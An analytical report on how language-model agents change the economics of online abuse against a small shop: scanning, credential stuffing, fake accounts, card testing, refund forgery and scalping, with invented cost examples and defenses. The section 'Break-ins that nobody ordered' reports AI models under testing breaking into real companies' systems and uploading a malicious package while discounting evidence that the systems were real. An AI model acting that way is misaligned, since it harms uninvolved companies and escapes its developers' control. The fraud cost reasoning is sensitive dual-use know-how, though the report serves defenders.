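Models seem to have contributed least to the searching itself. Ordinary software can look through 1.8 million apps or check ten thousand shops for an outdated plugin. Skilled people used to be needed after the search, for work such as sorting real finds from false ones and making sense of each unfamiliar system. The attack on the thirty AI companies shows most clearly how models help, because a fixed script would have failed wherever a target differed from the first. Because Anthropic's cases were hand-picked, they can't show how often a wide scan now ends in a break-in.

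Language-model agents reduce the effort of vulnerability scanning mainly by making its results easier to exploit. OWASP's list covers only part of this change because it excludes the exploitation of single flaws. A shop could therefore record as many scans under OAT-014 as last year even though each scan had become more dangerous.

### A hundred thousand flaws

Vulnerability scanning is useful only if there are flaws to find, and many have been recorded in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws and attacks on them, had counted 100,222 new entries in CVE, the public register of known flaws, by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the flaws with AI's help, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en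 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

Some of the rise in numbered vulnerabilities comes from changes in how flaws are recorded. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) relays an analysis by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. FIRST attributes the rise to AI, a 449% increase in advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a 3,119% increase in identification numbers assigned by VulnCheck itself, some of them to old flaws that had never had one. Numbering practices also differ between organisations. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project began numbering thousands of routine fixes in 2024.

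Attackers have been seen using about 1.4% of the flaws, and VulnCheck says this share is holding steady. That is not enough evidence to conclude that attackers ignore the flaws AI finds.

The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws has been steady only recently. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows it falling from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Over the last six months of that period, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and published flaws by 45%. The ratio divides the flaws that attackers were first seen using in a period, whenever they were published, by the flaws published in that period. It is therefore not the chance that a flaw published this year will be exploited, which nobody can know yet because exploitation often comes months or years after publication.

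More importantly, a steady share of a doubling total is a doubling number. Three separate counts of exploited flaws all rose:

| Who counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| US government list, counted by KBY Technologies | 224 | 324 by 27 November |
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

The VulnCheck figure for 2025 comes from VulnCheck (2026), the government figures from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), and Google's from Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). The totals differ because each organisation sets its own standard of evidence.

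Exploitation of new flaws appears to have sped up in the second half of the year, based on VulnCheck's counts. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, or about 80 a month. If the November total uses the same definition, another 868 followed in four and a half months, or about 190 a month. Until June, about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, even though more flaws were being published. That was consistent with the idea that attackers could handle only a limited number of new flaws. Since June, exploitation appears to have kept up with disclosure, though some of that could be due to better detection.

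The count also doesn't measure how widely each flaw is exploited, which matters most in mass scanning. A flaw enters VulnCheck's catalogue once, whether attackers used it against one shop or a hundred thousand. If models let criminals follow up ten times as many scan results on the same old flaws, the 1.4% would stay the same.

So far, attackers have not exploited AI-found flaws unusually often. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could trace to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The rate may rise, since *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine. However, much of the attack code that people publish with AI's help is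 useless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) explains that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a submission because it contains no attack code at all.

For a shop, the speed of exploitation is probably the more useful measure. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to turn published flaws into working attacks faster, more than to discover new ones. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was using it four days after publication, and five more groups were using it within a week. A third of the flaws first exploited in early 2026 were in systems for building websites, many of them in WordPress plugins. Updating plugins every quarter is riskier now than in 2025, when the risk was moderate.

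### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into real companies' systems while their developers were testing them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such cases. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN (2026) reported a similar break-in by a Meta model, and *The Indian Express* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

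These events fit the catalogues poorly. OWASP's definition doesn't include intent, so any website scanning involved would count as OAT-014, though the break-ins themselves fall outside the list. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's goal, and here the goal was to pass a test. A victim checking its logs that night would have seen an ordinary intrusion and should have responded to it as one.

Intent matters after an incident because a criminal who has been locked out will try again, whereas a laboratory can be telephoned, will usually stop, and may be able to say exactly what its model touched. Intent also affects the statistics, since counting test accidents as attacks would exaggerate how many criminals use agents, and leaving them out would hide a real source of harm. If the shop already keeps a note beside the OAT number on who or what was responsible, the note could also record whether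 anyone meant the harm, or "unknown" until the shop learns more. That would also suit the ten crawlers that took the shop down overnight.

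## Password attacks and fake accounts

Anyone can scrape or scan a site just by visiting it, but charging a customer's saved card or posting a review usually takes an account. An abuser can break into somebody else's account or open fake ones. OWASP lists two ways of breaking in, credential stuffing (OAT-008) and credential cracking (OAT-007), and uses "account creation" (OAT-019) for opening accounts in bulk. It also lists account aggregation (OAT-020), in which software gathers several accounts in one place and acts in them, often because their owner wants it to.

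### One try per customer

Credential stuffers rely on stolen passwords that people have reused, and never guess, according to OWASP's *OAT-008 Credential Stuffing*. OWASP's *OAT-007 Credential Cracking* describes attackers who have no stolen password and must guess, perhaps from a list of common ones.

A shop can stop most guessing by locking an account after ten wrong passwords. The lock does nothing against credential stuffing, because the attacker has one password for each customer and tries it once. Langlois, the lead data scientist for Verizon's yearly breach report, points out in *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing* that this hides the attack among ordinary logins.

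Infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer, took 1.7 billion credentials in the first half of 2026, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*. Langlois looked at the passwords saved on 14,742 infected devices and found that the median user had only 49 different passwords for every 100 saved logins. People whose computers are infected may be more careless than most, but password reuse is clearly common.

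A leak at an unimportant site can therefore harm an important one. According to OWASP's *Credential stuffing*, attackers who wanted to get into JPMorgan targeted the website of a charity race that the bank sponsors and its employees can enter.

### How much stuffing there is

Akamai counted 193 billion credential-stuffing attempts in 2020, according to its press release *Financial Services Continues Getting Bombarded with Credential Stuffing and Web Application Attacks* (2021). It had counted 47 billion in 2019, and it attributed part of the increase to having more customers and a better view of the attacks, according to Dark Reading's *Credential Stuffing Reaches 193 Billion Login Attempts Annually*. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), a study of bot defenses, misdates the 193 billion to 2024 and reports it as a 66% increase on the year before. The report it cites, Akamai's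 *Digital Fortresses Under Siege* (2024), contains no count of credential stuffing and was published in July 2024, before the year was over.

The correct date makes the number more useful because 2020 was before language-model agents, so scripts alone were making more than half a billion attempts a day. A year of attempts at that rate would cost $3.9 billion at the two cents an attempt assumed earlier for an agent, compared with $19 million at the hundredth of a cent assumed for a script.

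Newer studies mostly measure attacks as a share of login attempts. Langlois examined two years of logs from single sign-on services, which let people reach many systems through one login. Credential stuffing made up 19% of login attempts on the median day and 44% on the worst. The share was about 12% at small organisations and 25% at large ones. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*, Cloudflare (2026), which protects about a fifth of the web, found that bots of all kinds made 94% of the login attempts on its network. The two findings are compatible because Cloudflare's figure includes bots that log in for harmless reasons and covers many more kinds of site.

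Cloudflare also found that 46% of human login attempts used leaked credentials. PPC Land quotes 63% for all logins, from the same report. If both percentages come from the same login data, about 64% of the bots' attempts used leaked credentials. The rest would be an unknown mix of guessing and ordinary automation.

Sources differ on whether credential stuffing is growing. DataDome's count was flat overall in the year to June 2026, with surges and falls that Pogorelec attributes to attackers withdrawing to refresh their lists and change their infrastructure, then returning at full scale. According to LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Cybercrime Report* (2026), the attack rate at login rose by 89% in 2025, mostly in online retail, gaming and gambling. LexisNexis looks for fraud attempts in customers' transactions (about 116 billion that year, according to FF News), so people as well as bots can raise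 its rate.

In Verizon's 2026 breach report, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). However, Descope, which sells login software, explains that Verizon had added a category that absorbed some of the credential cases, so the new ranking may overstate how much passwords have declined in importance. Counted the old way, stolen credentials would have been the way in for 16% of breaches, compared with 22% a year earlier, and they played some part in 39%. These figures cover break-ins at organisations, so they are little evidence of what happens to customers' accounts at online shops.

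Neither Akamai's release nor Langlois's article gives the share of attempts that succeed, so the 0.1% in the bulk login example is an assumption. The rate could be that low even though password reuse is common. If one person in 500 on a stolen list has an account at the shop, and half of those people reused the leaked password, one attempt in a thousand will work.

### Why an agent adds little to each attempt

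In that example, the script earned $1,900 and the agent lost $18,000. To break even, the agent would need a success rate of 1%, ten times the script's. But people had chosen where to shop and which passwords to use before the first attempt, and a model can't log in with a wrong password, however well it reads the login page.

Trying stolen passwords in bulk is *little changed* by agents. The success rate could depend on the agent if a shop blocked scripts and let agents through, but the attacker would still lose money on the average attempt. Attackers also don't need agents to make up for a lack of skill. FedPayments Improvement, a US Federal Reserve site about payments, describes criminals selling ready-made account-takeover kits, with technical support, to buyers who know little about computers.

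Judgment could help a credential cracker more, since some guesses are better than others. A model given everything a person had posted might suggest likelier passwords than a standard list would. The cracker would still have only ten tries, and the research would rarely be worth doing for a $2 account, for the reason Herley gives about pets' names, though it might be for one valuable account, such as the shop owner's. For customers' accounts, cracking is also *little changed*.

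### After the password works

An agent looks more useful after a script has found which passwords work, because the abuser then pays to run the model on a thousand accounts instead of a million.

In the same invented example, the thief has 1,000 opened accounts and can sell them unsorted for $2 each. An agent could check each one for 20 cents, or $200 in all. If it finds 50 with $40 each in store credit, and the rest still sell for $1, the thief takes in $2,950 instead of $2,000, and profit rises from $1,900 to $2,650. A script could do the same sorting if every account were at one shop and the balance always appeared in the same place, so the agent's advantage is with accounts spread across many sites.

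Attempts to compromise accounts after login more than quadrupled in 2025, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). Agents should matter most at this stage, but scripts and people can also carry out these attacks, so the rise doesn't prove that agents were responsible.

Login pages also differ from shop to shop, so a stuffing script needs settings for each one. An agent, or a model that writes the settings, would remove that work. This would hardly help with an ordinary stolen list, because too few people on the list have accounts at a small shop for the attack to make money. If the listed passwords of ten people in a million work at the shoe shop, their accounts bring in $20, and the scripted attempts alone cost $100.

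Infostealers change this calculation because browsers store each password with its site's address, so a thief can pick out the few that belong to this shop. Perhaps there are 50, of which ten still work. Those accounts again bring in $20. Paying a programmer $20 to prepare a script would use up the whole gain, but 50 attempts by an agent cost $1. On these figures, small shops become *newly feasible* targets. The 50 logins would be nearly invisible in counts of billions. The attack also only loosely fits OWASP's definition of stuffing, because nobody has reused a password.

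### Opening false accounts

According to OWASP's *OAT-019 Account Creation*, abusers use accounts opened in bulk to send spam, launder money and goods, and distort reviews. None of this has happened yet at sign-up, so the site has to judge what the person intends to do.

Sign-up alone provides weak evidence that an account is fake. Centinel Analytica, which sells bot detection, suggests that "suspected automated signup" is often a more defensible label than "fake person", and recommends monitoring new accounts through their first use. It cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that ticket brokers got round Ticketmaster's purchase limits by creating thousands of accounts. The brokers were real buyers, but their accounts falsely appeared to belong to different customers.

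Creating a fake account takes more steps than testing a stolen password. The abuser has to complete a form that differs from site to site, answer a verification message, and give each account a name, address and profile that fit together. The account then needs a believable history. Scalpers open accounts days or weeks before a sale to let them "mature", according to Akamai. Auth0's *Signup Attack Playbook*, a guide for defenders, also lists account ageing among abusers' aims. A script could open 300 accounts on the shoe shop's site in an hour, but accounts that were all created on the same day and have never viewed a product are easy to spot. An agent could have each account browse now and then, and write each profile in a different style.

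A model can't supply a working phone number or a genuine identity document. Sites vary widely in what they ask for. Online shops usually want an email address and a few basic details, while financial firms want an address, a phone number and a social security number, according to Ping Identity's *Exploring New Account Fraud*.

The table uses invented prices to show how much this matters. It assumes that a person charges $5 to open one convincing account and keep it active, and that an agent does the same for 20 cents. It also assumes that an email address costs 1 cent, a phone number costs 50 cents, and a document good enough to pass costs $20.

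| What the site asks for | Cost with a person | Cost with an agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | $5.01 | $0.21 | 96% |
| Email address and phone number | $5.51 | $0.71 | 87% |
| Email address, phone number and identity document | $25.51 | $20.71 | 19% |

A rival who wanted 300 convincing reviewers at the shoe shop would pay $63 instead of about $1,500. Convincing accounts therefore become much *cheaper* where sign-up is easy, but only slightly cheaper where it requires documents. The cost of throwaway accounts is *little changed*, since scripts already open them for almost nothing.

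Identity documents are hard to fake only if the site checks them properly. A model can invent a social security number in the right format, but it can't add that number to government records. Fraudsters get round this with synthetic identities, which mix real details, often stolen, with invented ones. Akamai says they now use language models to build such "Frankenstein" accounts. Synthetic identities featured in 11% of frauds in 2025, eight times as many as in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybercrime Report* (2026), which relays LexisNexis's figures and links the rise to the spread of agents. The two did coincide, but fraudsters were mixing real and invented details long before that, and the rise may partly reflect better recognition.

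### Counting false accounts

HUMAN Security counted more than 200,000 attempts per company to create fake accounts in 2023 (*Quadrillion Report*, 2024). DataDome, which covers a different set of sites, measured a 34.5% rise in such attempts over the year to June 2026.

The number of accounts a social network removes is a poor guide to how many fake accounts remain. If a crude script opens a million accounts and the network deletes them within an hour, the network can report a million removals. A few hundred accounts that agents keep plausible for a year add nothing to that total until somebody notices them. A fall in removals could therefore mean that there are fewer fake accounts or that they are harder to detect.

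AI has made fake accounts more valuable in one industry, because AI companies give new users free credits. Sysdesign-wiki, a set of online notes on system design, values these credits at $5 to $50 of computing per account. Since an account with a phone number costs 71 cents, opening accounts for the credits would be very profitable with or without an agent. The notes also summarise a May 2026 disclosure by the payments company Stripe that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies had links to people opening multiple accounts. The shoe shop's equivalent is a first-purchase discount, which it could protect by tying it to a payment card or delivery address instead of an account.

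### Logging in for a customer

A runner who asks an assistant to compare her orders from two shoe shops and check her bank balance gives it three logins. This closely matches OWASP's *OAT-020 Account Aggregation*, which covers software that merges one user's information from several applications and may also change account details. The definition also covers software that gathers the accounts of many users of one application, which fits a company that runs the same assistant for thousands of one shop's customers.

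The case for the runner is that the account is hers and she could do by hand everything the assistant does. Shops don't object when her browser fills in the password. Netacea's *What Is Account Aggregation?* accepts that people often use aggregation for legitimate reasons. For someone who can't easily use the shop's pages, an agent may be the only practical way to use their account.

The shop knows only that somebody has entered the right password. Netacea points out that an attacker who gets into an aggregating service also reaches the information from the linked accounts. The shop didn't choose that service and can't inspect it, but may end up refunding the attacker's orders. A password also doesn't limit an agent to its task, so an agent sent to check a delivery can change the delivery address. Shops also have a commercial motive to object to agents, because customers who send one don't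 see the shop's recommendations, but that alone is a weak reason to call the visit a threat.

Both cases are good, but they apply to different actions. The runner's case is stronger when the agent only reads an order's status, because the shop has little to lose. When the agent changes an address or spends money, the shop loses something if there is a mistake or a theft, so it can reasonably ask for further proof.

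The runner's risk also depends on how she gives the agent access. If she hands over her password, a breach at the assistant's operator exposes her shop account, and any other account with the same password, until she changes it. If she logs in herself and lets the agent continue in that session, the operator doesn't need to keep the password, but the agent can still do anything she could. The safest arrangement is for the shop to issue a limited permission, perhaps to read orders and spend up to $150, which she can withdraw at any time. A small shop probably won't offer this until its checkout software includes it.

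Some of the eightfold rise in AI requests to login pages probably comes from aggregation in this sense. Agents have made aggregation easier, but whether it counts as a threat depends on what the shop accepts and whether it does any harm.

### Defenses at the login page

Langlois blames successful credential stuffing on reused passwords and on customers who don't turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code. He suggests rewarding customers who turn it on.

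Passkeys replace the password with a pair of keys. The customer's device creates both, keeps the private key and gives the shop the public one. At each login the shop sends a random challenge, the customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the challenge, and the shop checks the signature against the public key. Customers have no password to reuse, and a thief who copied the shop's database would find nothing that opens an account elsewhere, so stuffing and cracking almost never succeed.

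That holds only if the shop switches the password off. If it keeps password login for customers who lose their phones, bots will use it. Infostealers also take session tokens, which a site uses to recognise a browser that has already logged in. Help Net Security, reporting Cloudflare's findings, notes that stolen tokens bypass multi-factor authentication entirely. They would bypass a passkey login too. Passkeys don't prevent fake accounts either, since an abuser can register a passkey for each one.

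A shop that keeps passwords can compare them with collections of leaked ones. Cloudflare's 46% figure implies that a typical site that refused every leaked password would turn away nearly half of its customers' own login attempts. Asking those customers for an emailed code and a new password would be gentler. The check also misses passwords that infostealers stole recently and nobody has published. Causey's *Credential Stuffing Prevention Cheat Sheet* also suggests not using email addresses as usernames. A stolen email address and password would then often fail even if the customer had reused the password, but customers might forget their usernames.

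Extra verification at risky moments reduces what a thief can earn from a stolen account. The shop lets the login through and asks for more proof only when somebody changes the address or spends from a saved card. If that stops nine in ten thefts, the thief's income in the invented example falls by 90%, which cuts the $1,900 profit to $100. The thief who paid an agent to sort the accounts loses $5.

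The same check works for customers' agents, provided the shop sends it to the account's owner and not to the visitor. The runner gets a prompt on her phone, sees that her assistant wants to buy the shoes, and approves the purchase with her fingerprint. She would not approve a purchase by a thief's agent. An emailed code would be worse, because an assistant that can read her inbox can enter the code without her knowing that the shop had asked for it.

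## Card fraud, hoarding and unfair buying

An abuser can reach the checkout with an account, or without one at a shop that allows guest orders. Eight of OWASP's threats concern what happens there. Carding (OAT-001), card cracking (OAT-010), token cracking (OAT-002) and cashing out (OAT-012) involve payments and codes. Scalping (OAT-005), denial of inventory (OAT-021), sniping (OAT-013) and expediting (OAT-006) involve stock and timing.

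### Guessing cards and codes

Thieves who buy a batch of stolen card numbers seldom know which ones still work, according to OWASP's *OAT-001 Carding*, so they test them all. Card cracking involves guessing a card's missing details, and token cracking involves guessing a voucher code.

A three-digit security code has 1,000 possible values, so guessing one takes about 500 tries on average. That costs five cents with a script, at the hundredth of a cent per attempt assumed earlier, and $10 with an agent at two cents per attempt. The agent guesses no better than the script because it has no information about the code. A bank can stop both by refusing the card after a few wrong codes.

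A model could guess voucher codes better than a script when people chose the codes, such as SPRING25 for a spring sale. Long random codes remove that advantage. Suppose 1,000 of a shop's vouchers are valid and each scripted guess costs a hundredth of a cent. If each code has six digits, one guess in 1,000 works and each voucher found costs ten cents. If each has eight characters drawn from a set of 32, there are about 1.1 trillion possible codes, and each voucher found would cost about $110,000.

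Being small protects a shop less from carding than from credential stuffing, because the thief needs only a checkout that lets the card tests through, not many customers or anything worth stealing. Scripts already exploit such checkouts, so all three kinds of guessing are *little changed* by agents.

Visa's data are consistent with that verdict. In the second half of 2025, Visa blocked 13% more bulk tests of card details, which it calls "enumeration" attacks, than a year earlier, while losses from them fell 16%, according to its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). The company credits its own defenses. Michael Jabbara, a senior Visa executive, says in American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026) that AI has "dramatically lowered the barrier to entry for fraud". That may be true of scams, but a 13% rise in blocked card-testing attacks looks modest.

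The fall in losses may be a poor guide to card testing in 2025, though. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) analysed card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to testing attacks at least 12 months earlier. Criminals seem to hold cards until the victims have stopped watching their accounts. If this delay is typical, many losses in late 2025 came from cards tested in 2024, and any effect of AI on testing in 2025 would appear only in later figures.

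### Turning cards into money

A thief has to turn a working card number into goods or cash to profit from it, a step that Bergeron and colleagues call monetization in the Fight Fraud Framework. OWASP's *OAT-012 Cashing Out* lists several methods: sending goods to a reshipper who forwards them, transferring money to a mule's account, returning products for a refund, and claiming other people's tax refunds.

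Suppose a thief has 1,000 working cards and helpers who can accept 100 parcels before shops recognise their addresses. Each parcel holds a $130 pair of shoes that resells for $65, so the thief takes in $6,500, less the helpers' pay. An agent that finds more cards would add nothing to this, while one that recruits a helper who can take 20 more parcels would add up to $1,300.

The need to move stolen money also limits bank thefts. When victims report a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask banks to freeze it. It did this in 3,900 cases in 2025, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion thieves had tried to take, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). These were presumably the more hopeful cases, since banks cannot freeze money that has already gone. Some account takeovers now involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks. A script can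 send 50 transfers, but somebody has to find 50 usable accounts beforehand and get the money out afterwards.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a method that gets round the delivery problem. A criminal advertises discounted goods through a fake social media profile, takes an honest customer's money, and then buys the item from a real shop with a stolen card. The goods go to the customer, so the criminal needs no reshipper. The work consists of writing adverts and answering buyers' questions, and agents could make it cheaper. Squire's simulated marketplace scam suggests that models can persuade buyers in this way.

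Conversation also helps a thief get past the one-time codes that banks send to approve a payment. A model can't guess a code on a victim's phone, but it may be able to talk the victim into reading it out. UK Finance says that criminals commonly do this already. Its figures for purchases with stolen card details online, by phone or by post show many small thefts:

| | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
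| Cases | 1.44 million | 2.83 million | 3.20 million |
| Losses | £432.3m | £412.5m | £423.5m |
| Average loss per case | £300 | £146 | £132 |

Most of the fall in the average loss came before language-model agents existed, although one would expect a fall if AI had made thefts cheaper to commit and smaller ones worthwhile. UK Finance credits the extra checks on payments for the fall. Card fraud also took a slightly smaller share of card spending in 2025 than in 2024.

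Payment checks seem to make a large difference elsewhere in Europe too. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require a second proof of identity and shops often don't ask for one (EBA, 2025). Those shops may differ in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. Losses on European cards still rose by 29% in 2024, to €1.329 billion, and the two bodies warn that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into approving payments themselves.

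The FBI's figures suggest that AI has so far mattered more for persuading victims than for making fraudulent purchases. Its 2025 report counted AI-related complaints for the first time, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, leaving $261 million for all other crimes. The FBI thinks the total may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a model wrote to them. Credit card and cheque fraud of all kinds ranked tenth by loss, at $282 million. That figure is probably too low as well, because people whose banks refund them have little reason to complain to the FBI.

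### Refunds on forged evidence

A customer at the shoe shop writes that her shoes arrived with a torn sole and attaches a photograph. Return postage would cost the shop more than a damaged pair is worth, so it refunds her and lets her keep them. Such a photograph used to be reasonable evidence because a convincing fake took skill to make. Image generators have removed most of that difficulty, and a language model can write the complaint and answer the shop's questions.

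Forged evidence matters more than the small saving in labour because it raises the success rate of false claims. If a claim takes half an hour by hand, worth perhaps $10, and wins a pair that resells for $65, labour was not what stopped people. Suppose the shop accepts 20% of claims without a photograph and 80% with a good one. The claimant pays $130 for the shoes, gets that back if the claim succeeds, and resells them for $65 either way. Before labour, the average result goes from a loss of $39 to a gain of $39, so the claim becomes worth making.

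Refund fraud would then be *newly feasible* for some people, though each claim still needs a paid order, a delivery address and an account without a suspicious history. The shop can ask for the shoes back, check the courier's records, or refund new accounts more slowly, all of which depend on facts the claimant can't generate.

The size of the problem is harder to establish. UK Finance's card figures cover fraud by someone other than the cardholder, so they leave out real customers who lie about their orders. Refund fraud isn't among the FBI's ten costliest crime types. Visa says AI-made content can look just like legitimate business material, which makes many older fraud indicators unreliable. Cifas, a non-profit that runs Britain's National Fraud Database, reported growing concern about digitally manipulated documents in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud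 Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). Yet its filings for false identities fell by 35%, which could mean fewer forgeries or better ones.

### Why speed favors scripts

In a sale that lasts seconds, a language-model agent does better than a human buyer but much worse than the tools scalpers already have. Suppose 200 pairs of limited-edition shoes go on sale and a scalper's script completes the checkout in one second. An agent has to choose the size, fill the basket, enter the address, enter the card and confirm. If the model takes four seconds per page, the agent finishes after 20 seconds, when the script's owner has already bought the shoes. A person who needs a minute would be slower than both.

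Sniping, which is most familiar from online auctions according to F5's *OWASP Automated Threats*, is *little changed* by language-model agents because it depends even more on timing. A model might judge what a pair of rare shoes is worth, but it can do that the day before, and a script can send the bid in the last second. An auction site can make sniping pointless by extending the deadline whenever a late bid arrives.

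Most denial of inventory is also cheaper with a script. If the shop holds a basket for ten minutes, keeping all 200 pairs off sale for eight hours takes 9,600 holds, which would cost 96 cents with a script and $192 with an agent at two cents each. But OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* also covers restaurant tables, hotel rooms, appointment slots and places in a queue. A small restaurant that confirms bookings by exchanging messages is a poor target for a script, and an agent could make false bookings there *cheaper*.

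Agents may also hoard stock when nobody intends it. Many shops show the delivery charge only after a customer has put something in the basket. Suppose 500 runners each send an agent to compare the full price of a pair of shoes at three shops. If every agent adds a pair to a basket at each shop and then buys only one, 1,000 pairs are left in baskets that nobody will pay for. OWASP's definition would cover this, though a shop could prevent it by showing the full price earlier or by reserving stock only once payment begins.

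Expediting means speeding up tedious tasks. Of the four, it is the one that agents change most for ordinary people, and it becomes a threat when a site relies on the task being tedious. Suppose the shop gives $2 of credit for a ten-minute survey, assuming that people who take the trouble will answer honestly. An agent could finish it for about 11 cents, the upper end of nekuda's median costs for short tasks, and the shop would be paying for invented opinions. This abuse is *newly feasible* wherever the forms differ too much for one script to handle.

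### The ticket brokers' hired buyers

The best-documented cases of unfair buying concern concert tickets, because the United States has a law about them. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids bypassing the measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it only once before a presidential order in 2025 made ticket resale a priority, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

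In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, the company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. Forty-nine genuine customers could have bought up to 294 under that limit, so every account could have stayed within it.

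In April 2026, the US District Court for the District of Maryland rejected the brokers' argument that the Act didn't apply to them because they used no bots (*Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC*, 2026). The judge pointed out that the Act covers "any person" and never mentions bots. The brokers had also claimed that Ticketmaster encouraged them, but the judge held that the Act applies however vigorously a ticket seller enforces its own limits. The decision only lets the case proceed, and the FTC still has to prove its allegations. The FTC is also suing Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, under the Act. Live Nation says the Maryland ruling supports its own bid for dismissal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company’s bid* (2026).

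The second broker, Elite Events, settled in 2026. The FTC alleged that it had employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through accounts with invented names and thousands of card numbers. Its owners had boasted about the business in a television documentary the year before. The settlement sets a penalty of $10.7 million but suspends all but $300,000 because the defendants can't pay. The company allegedly bought more than 100,000 tickets, so the payment comes to less than $3 a ticket. For one Metallica concert, it bought tickets for $50 to $270 each and resold them for $100 to $400. The settlement also bans the owners from using these methods, which may deter them more than the payment does.

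According to the court, Key Investment Group made about $5.7 million from 107,265 tickets, or roughly $53 each. (The FTC's ticket count is much higher, and the ruling doesn't explain the difference.) If a hired buyer earns $6 an hour and needs five minutes per ticket, the labour costs 50 cents. An agent might cost 11 cents, but the saving would hardly affect a business with a $53 margin. Agents therefore leave scalping at famous sales *little changed*, whether scripts or hired people now do the buying. They could make it *newly feasible* at small shops that don't justify a custom script.

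The BOTS Act would treat a broker's agent like a hired buyer, because the law depends on what the broker circumvents, whatever the tool. It covers only event tickets, so it does not protect a shoe shop's limit of one pair per customer.

### When every runner sends an agent

Suppose 5,000 runners want the 200 pairs of shoes and there are no scalpers. If they all buy by hand, each has a 4% chance of getting a pair. If 500 of them send agents, which finish before anyone typing, the agents take every pair, so their owners have a 40% chance and the other 4,500 runners have none. If all 5,000 send agents, each runner has a 4% chance again but also has to pay for an agent.

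Shopping agents can also overload the shop's website. An agent told to watch for the sale might reload the page every ten seconds for a week beforehand. Five thousand of them would send 500 requests a second, 25 times what the server in the earlier crawler example could handle. Scalping usually causes this kind of traffic problem, but here no one is scalping, and blocking the heaviest user wouldn't help because every visitor behaves the same way.

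A draw solves the problem of speed. The shop accepts entries all day and picks 200 winners at random, so a script, an agent and a person who enters at lunchtime have equal chances. What counts then is the number of entries. Suppose a scalper adds 300 false accounts to the 5,000 real ones and earns $50 on each pair. The scalper can expect about 11 pairs, worth $566. Whether that is profitable depends on the cost of a convincing account, and the invented prices from the discussion of fake accounts give these results:

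| What the draw asks for | Profit with accounts made by hand | Profit with accounts made by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | −$937 | $503 |
| Email address and phone number | −$1,087 | $353 |
| Email address, phone number and identity document | −$7,087 | −$5,647 |

On these figures, a scalper entering a draw with easy sign-up would lose money using people but profit using agents. Checking documents would make the scalper lose money again, but it is excessive for a pair of shoes. The shop might instead allow one entry per payment card and delivery address, though the ticket brokers had thousands of card numbers, so a limit per card doesn't reliably limit each person to one entry. It could also let customers who bought shoes last year enter first, since a scalper can't create last year's purchases now.

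### When software buys for the customer

Until recently, an online shop could treat a purchase made by software as a warning sign, because few honest customers bought things that way. It had reason to suspect a visitor that connected from a data centre, filled in forms without hesitation and used a new device. A customer's shopping agent may do all of these things, so they are now weaker evidence of abuse, even if criminals behave as they did before.

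How much weaker depends on the mix of fraudulent and honest orders. Suppose software places 100 fraudulent orders a month at a shop, each of which would cost the shop $150, and the shop earns $30 on an honest order. Blocking all software saves $15,000. If customers' agents place 50 orders, blocking them costs only $1,500. If they place 600, it costs $18,000, which is $3,000 more than it saves. The shop breaks even at 500 honest orders, when fraud makes up a sixth of purchases by software. Most shops are probably well short of that, given how few agent transactions even Uber and DoorDash have reported, but the calculation will change as more customers use agents.

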